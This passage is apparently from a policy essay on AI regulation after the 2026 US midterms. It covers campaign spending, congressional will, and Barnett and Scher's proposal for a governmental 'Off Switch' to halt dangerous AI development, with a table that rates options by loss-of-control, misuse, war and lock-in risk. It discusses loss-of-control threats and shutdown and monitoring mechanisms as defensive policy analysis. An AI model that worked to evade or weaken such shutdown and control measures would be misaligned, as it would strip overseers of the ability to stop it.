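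Groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million on campaigns, by Gage's figures, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. This counts against the view that industry money settles the matter. Elections are only part of politics, though. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that years of public anger about social media never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation.

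Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, observes that the new majority can investigate the administration and bargain over its spending. If its committees also demand records from developers, political will could produce information that officials never had. The case for putting information first assumes the reverse order, in which information comes before political will.

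### Building an off switch before anyone wants to use it

Political will can form suddenly, but governments need time to build the means of acting on it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until September 2028. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) therefore want governments to build an "Off Switch" before there is agreement to use it. This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, monitor what they are running, and agree in advance on how to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction the likely result of the present course.

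Barnett and Scher hope that a halt will follow and last, possibly for decades, until researchers can justify going on. Their case for building the switch does not depend on that hope, because people who think a halt is unnecessary today may still want the ability to order one in case they are wrong. Building the switch also takes less political will than using it, since no company has to stop anything yet.

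They compare this plan with three alternatives: a race by the US government to build advanced AI itself, the current light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The ratings in the table are their judgements, not measurements.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
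| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as medium for their own preferred option, so they accept that it carries some of the danger that critics of wider powers fear. They also admit that it would be difficult to build and is not a complete strategy. A worldwide off switch would require an agreement with China, which would take a good deal of political will before there is anything to switch off. A national version would be easier to start. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require American developers to maintain the means to shut their systems down, is a modest example.

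A shutdown switch is of little use after the soft point of no return, because nobody will be willing to press it even though it still works. Governments could delay that point by limiting the disruption a halt would cause. Payment systems, hospitals and the armed forces would need to be able to run for some weeks without frontier models, and to practise doing so, as hospitals test their emergency generators.
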